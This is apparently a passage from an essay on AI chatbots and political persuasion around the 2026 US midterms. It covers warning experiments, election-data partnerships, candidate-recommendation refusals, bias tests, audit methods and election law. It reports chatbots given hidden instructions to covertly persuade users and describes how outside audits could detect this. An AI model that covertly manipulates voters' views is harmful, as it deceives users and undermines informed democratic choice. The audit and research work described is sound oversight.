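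The warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tells people that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side. It doesn't mention parties. Orchinik and Rand tested it on 1,992 people who discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and on 1,216 who discussed one of 15 topics, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5.

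Labels identify a message's author but not its purpose. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

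| Message | Change in persuasion compared with no message (95% interval) | Difference by knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's data favours the other party, with details about Altman | −28% (−40 to −16) | None detected, by self-rated knowledge of the topic |
| ChatGPT's data favours the other party | −23% (−35 to −9) | None detected, by the same measure |
| AI systems can be biased | −2% (−17 to 12) | Not reported |
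| Chatbots can be told to persuade | −46% (−58 to −33) | Not reported |
| An expert AI model wrote this | 1% (−18 to 20) | None detected, by prior knowledge of the policy |

The messages that worked gave people a reason to expect one-sided arguments. Neither a general reminder about bias nor the AI label had a detectable effect, although 94.6% of the people who saw the label believed it. Calling the model an expert may have made it more credible. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content. These labels give readers accurate information but will probably do little to make the content less persuasive.

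Some participants in the second experiment by Orchinik and Rand also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, and this made no detectable difference. Including those people, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48%. A separate calculation put the average reduction at about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Some of the attitude change without a warning may have had nothing to do with the chatbot's arguments, in which case the warnings removed more than 48% of the change those arguments caused.

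This evidence does not show that warnings work equally well for people who know little about politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison compared people by how much they said they knew about the economic topic, and the comparison was imprecise. Their strongest warning reduced persuasion by 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 4, with a standard error of 0.086. The standard error of the difference between two equal halves of the sample would be twice as large. If the warning worked three times as well in one half as in the other (0.51 and 0.17 points), the experiment would have had about an even chance of detecting the difference.

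Theories of opinion change predict different results from a better test. In Zaller's account, a warning that names the other party should help less informed people most, because it points out a conflict they would otherwise miss. But the transcripts suggest that warned participants resisted by arguing. They wrote and pushed back more, and showed little sign of dismissing the chatbot or losing interest. People need facts to argue back, so those who know fewer facts may benefit less from being suspicious.

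### The cost to learning

A warning can also keep people from accepting information that would benefit them. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed ChatGPT to argue for the view that most academic economists hold and not to invent evidence. Among people who saw no warning, 34.4% gave up their misconception entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning. The warning also made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

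Orchinik and Rand always instructed the chatbots in their experiments to persuade, so the results don't show how their warning affects people's response to a fair answer. The warning didn't significantly reduce trust in AI, which suggests that any unwarranted distrust it causes may be limited. They recommend looking for warnings that make people more discerning rather than more sceptical of everything.

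The earlier tram example, in which less informed people's support started at 50, shows what is at stake. Suppose a warning halves the movement in every conversation:

| Less informed people's support | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| After hearing both sides | 56 | 53 |
| After hearing only arguments for the tram | 66 | 58 |

If 56 is the standard, the warning brings people 8 points closer to it after a one-sided conversation and leaves them 3 points short of it after a balanced one. It therefore helps on average only if more than about 27% of their political conversations are one-sided.

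A campaign's chatbot easily passes that threshold, since nearly all its conversations are one-sided. A general chatbot that mostly answers factual questions probably doesn't. The evidence therefore supports a prominent warning on campaign chatbots, for instance in the first message of a text exchange, more than a permanent warning on every chatbot. The warning should say that the chatbot is designed to win support for a candidate, because disclosing only that it is an AI would probably change little.

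### Official voting information

The large AI companies have put most of their visible effort into providing facts about how to vote. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a connection between ChatGPT and Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit that compiles registration rules, deadlines and polling places with state and local officials. By 20 October, the connection was working in the United States across languages, with links to official sources.

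Google uses the same organisation's data. Democracy Works announced in *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (September 2026) that the information would appear in Google's AI search tools and then in the Gemini app. This is a large change from 2024, when Google restricted how Gemini answered election questions.

In April 2026, Anthropic said that Claude would show people who asked about voting a banner linking to TurboVote, a Democracy Works site (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026). In October, the company announced that Claude would draw its answers directly from the Democracy Works database, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026).

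The second approach suits less informed voters better because correct data in the answer reaches everyone who asks. A banner helps only people who click on it, and people who suspect that an answer may be out of date have the most reason to click. In the June test by de la Fuente and colleagues, one model relied on outdated information in a fifth of its English answers. Repeating that test would show whether the new connections have fixed this and closed the gap between English and Spanish.

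Official data can't help with the choice between candidates, however, and that is where persuasion matters.

### Refusing to recommend a candidate

Many chatbots avoid saying whom to vote for, but their consistency varies by model and question. The company Evertune tested six AI products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, for *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, and none named a candidate when simply asked for a recommendation. *LLMs as voting advice machines* tested whether 12 models would match American voters with a party. Refusal rates ranged from 6.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 91.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, although Gemini 3 Flash readily chose parties for German voters in the simulation by Atkinson and Saproza.

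Refusals can themselves introduce a partisan lean. When Gemini 3 Flash did answer, it recommended only Democrats (8.3% of all requests). Most of the other models recommended the two parties about equally often, so the mix of voters in the test probably doesn't explain this lean.

People who know more about an election can also get around a refusal more easily. Claude first gave the Los Angeles voter interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer links to voter guides. It gave her a candidate's name when she asked how to stop a particular candidate for mayor, a question that requires knowing who is running and who might win. Someone who just asks whom to vote for is more likely to get only links.

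That may still be the better outcome if the recommendation would have been slanted. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that all the most popular chatbots in a Danish study tended to favour certain parties when asked for voting advice. Yet Atkinson and Saproza's simulation suggests that the least interested voters would gain most from a recommendation, even from a model with a clear lean. A chatbot could avoid most of this conflict by asking about the voter's priorities and showing how each party compares on them, without naming a winner. A voter with little knowledge would get the comparison without needing to know what to ask.

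### Tests for even-handedness and rules on misuse

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias. Anthropic gives a model requests that express views from across the political spectrum and checks whether it treats them equally. A model scores badly if it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%, and the company has published the method and questions so that others can repeat the test.

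Bernard (2026) notes in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that OpenAI and Anthropic both count a refusal to discuss certain political topics as a sign of bias. That gives them a reason to let their chatbots answer more political questions. Google's election statement didn't discuss bias.

A high score is stronger evidence about an answer's tone and effort than about which facts it includes. Two answers can be equally long and courteous while one relies on a partisan website. A score averaged over many topics can also hide partisan answers that cancel out, as Aldahoul and Ibrahim found. Well-informed people can supply a missing fact themselves, but for people who can't, the selection of facts matters more than the tone. A test that checked answers for important omissions would protect them better.

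Misuse rules limit what campaigns can do with the models. OpenAI doesn't accept political advertisements and prohibits using its products to mass-produce campaign messages, though campaigns may use them for planning and everyday writing. Google requires political advertisers to disclose synthetic content (Richardson, 2026, *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*).

Anthropic tested how well its models follow its election rules, using 300 harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In simulated attempts to run influence operations over several messages, Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%. Requests that broke the election rules were rare, making up about 0.002% of American conversations in the September sample Anthropic described, or about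 five in 250,000.

But a campaign can choose another company's models. According to Bernard, xAI, the maker of Grok, had no clear election policy in June 2026, and Meta's election statement contained no information about safeguards for its AI models. One company's rule therefore protects voters only from campaigns that want to use that company's models.

### Audits from outside

Users are unlikely to uncover a hidden political instruction by themselves, given that participants in the eight-week field experiment rated the persuasive chatbot as only slightly more biased. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. Independent auditors who keep asking identical questions can therefore notice when the answers become more political. Such an audit could work like this:

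1. Auditors write several hundred questions about policies, candidates and everyday subjects such as jobs.
2. They put each question to several chatbots more than once, because answers vary by chance.
3. Raters who don't know the date or the name of the chatbot judge which side each answer favours.
4. The auditors repeat the process every week and compare the results.

Let p₁ be the share of answers that favour one side in the first round and p₂ the share in a later round. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, the auditors need roughly:

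**Answers per round = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% requires about 385 answers in each round, and detecting a rise from 50% to 55% requires about 1,560. A program can collect that many answers quickly, whereas an experiment on differences between voters may need tens of thousands of people. These figures for answers assume that each answer is independent, but repeated answers to the same question tend to be similar, so the auditors should add new questions rather than repeat existing ones.

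If every chatbot's answers shift in the same week, the cause is probably a news event or a source they share. A shift in only one chatbot's answers requires more explanation from the company that runs it. A single audit like the Danish one can detect a lean but not a change over time, and it can't distinguish the effect of a new instruction from an existing tendency of the model.

Auditors also need to ask chatbots about topics other than politics. The chatbot in the field experiment mentioned a basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, when the subject came up naturally. An audit of 100 typical conversations would have a 97% chance of producing at least one mention (1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰). One mention would prove little, but several would be unusual compared with a chatbot that almost never raises the subject.

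Audits require nothing from voters, so they protect less informed people as much as anyone else, provided the chatbot treats everyone alike. A chatbot that remembers its users might not. Auditors could check by asking the same questions from pairs of accounts, one whose user clearly follows politics and one whose user says they never do. If the second account received fewer opposing arguments or more direct recommendations, the audit would have found a harm specific to less informed people that tests with new accounts would miss.

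### What the law covers

The EU's regulation on political advertising (2024/900), which has applied in full since October 2025, restricts targeting regardless of how much people know about politics. Online political advertisers may use personal data to choose an audience only if they collected the data from the people concerned and those people explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Advertisers may not profile people using sensitive data such as political opinions. Acronym's programme, which chose Americans using scores that data companies had estimated, would have broken these rules in the EU because the data didn't come from the voters.

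The regulation covers messages from political actors and other messages designed to influence a vote. It probably covers a party's persuasive chatbot, but not a general-purpose chatbot with an unintended political bias.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation" in ways that materially distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Low political knowledge isn't on that list. A lawyer could argue that it often results from poverty, since the Act's preamble mentions extreme poverty. But many comfortable people also know little about politics, and this reading wouldn't protect them. A regulator would also have to show that a changed vote significantly harms somebody, which is hard to do for a single ballot.

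Low political knowledge therefore probably falls outside this ban when it is a person's only vulnerability. The same article bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, again if significant harm is likely. A chatbot with secret instructions to change votes fits this second ban better, whoever uses it.

More than twenty US states have laws on deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video in elections. These were still the most common state rules on AI and elections in 2026, but they don't address chatbots that argue in text. California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, is more relevant because it prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. A campaign can comply by disclosing that its chatbot is a bot, however one-sided the chatbot's arguments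 are. The law also defines "online" in terms of websites and apps, so it may not cover ordinary text messages, the channel campaigns used most for AI conversations in 2026.

OpenAI supports a proposed federal law against knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. Bernard observes that the proposal doesn't appear to place any burden on the companies whose models produce such content.

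### The objection from paternalism

Singling out uninformed voters for protection can seem insulting because it treats them as less able to judge an argument. Democracies give adults a vote without testing what they know. American states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and any official sorting of voters by knowledge would remind people of that, even if it were meant to help.

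Sorting people by political knowledge also requires a way to measure it, and the available measures are poor. A rule based on a standard knowledge quiz would misclassify some people and single out more women than men. A company could instead infer knowledge from people's conversations, but it would then hold profiles that political campaigns would like to buy.

Supporters of targeted help can reply that it takes nothing away from anyone. A library class for first-time voters doesn't stop them from hearing campaign arguments. People also can't ask for a counterargument they have never heard of, so leaving them alone isn't neutral when a campaign is speaking to them. This is a good defence of help that people can see and decline, but it doesn't justify a chatbot that quietly gives someone simpler or more cautious political answers because it has classed them as uninformed.

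A safeguard for everyone can help less informed people most, so there is often no need to test people's knowledge and single out the less informed. In the earlier example of 100 election questions, halving the chatbot's error rate in English would spare less informed people 3.6 wrong answers and well-informed people 0.6. If the groups were the same size, less informed people would get 86% of the benefit.

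The same approach could work for persuasion. A general chatbot could include the main opposing argument whenever it makes a case about a disputed policy. Well-informed users could skip an argument they already knew, while others would see one they wouldn't have known to ask for. Researchers could test this by giving users a political knowledge quiz, randomly adding the opposing argument to some conversations, and measuring whether it brings low scorers closer to the views they reach after hearing both sides in full.
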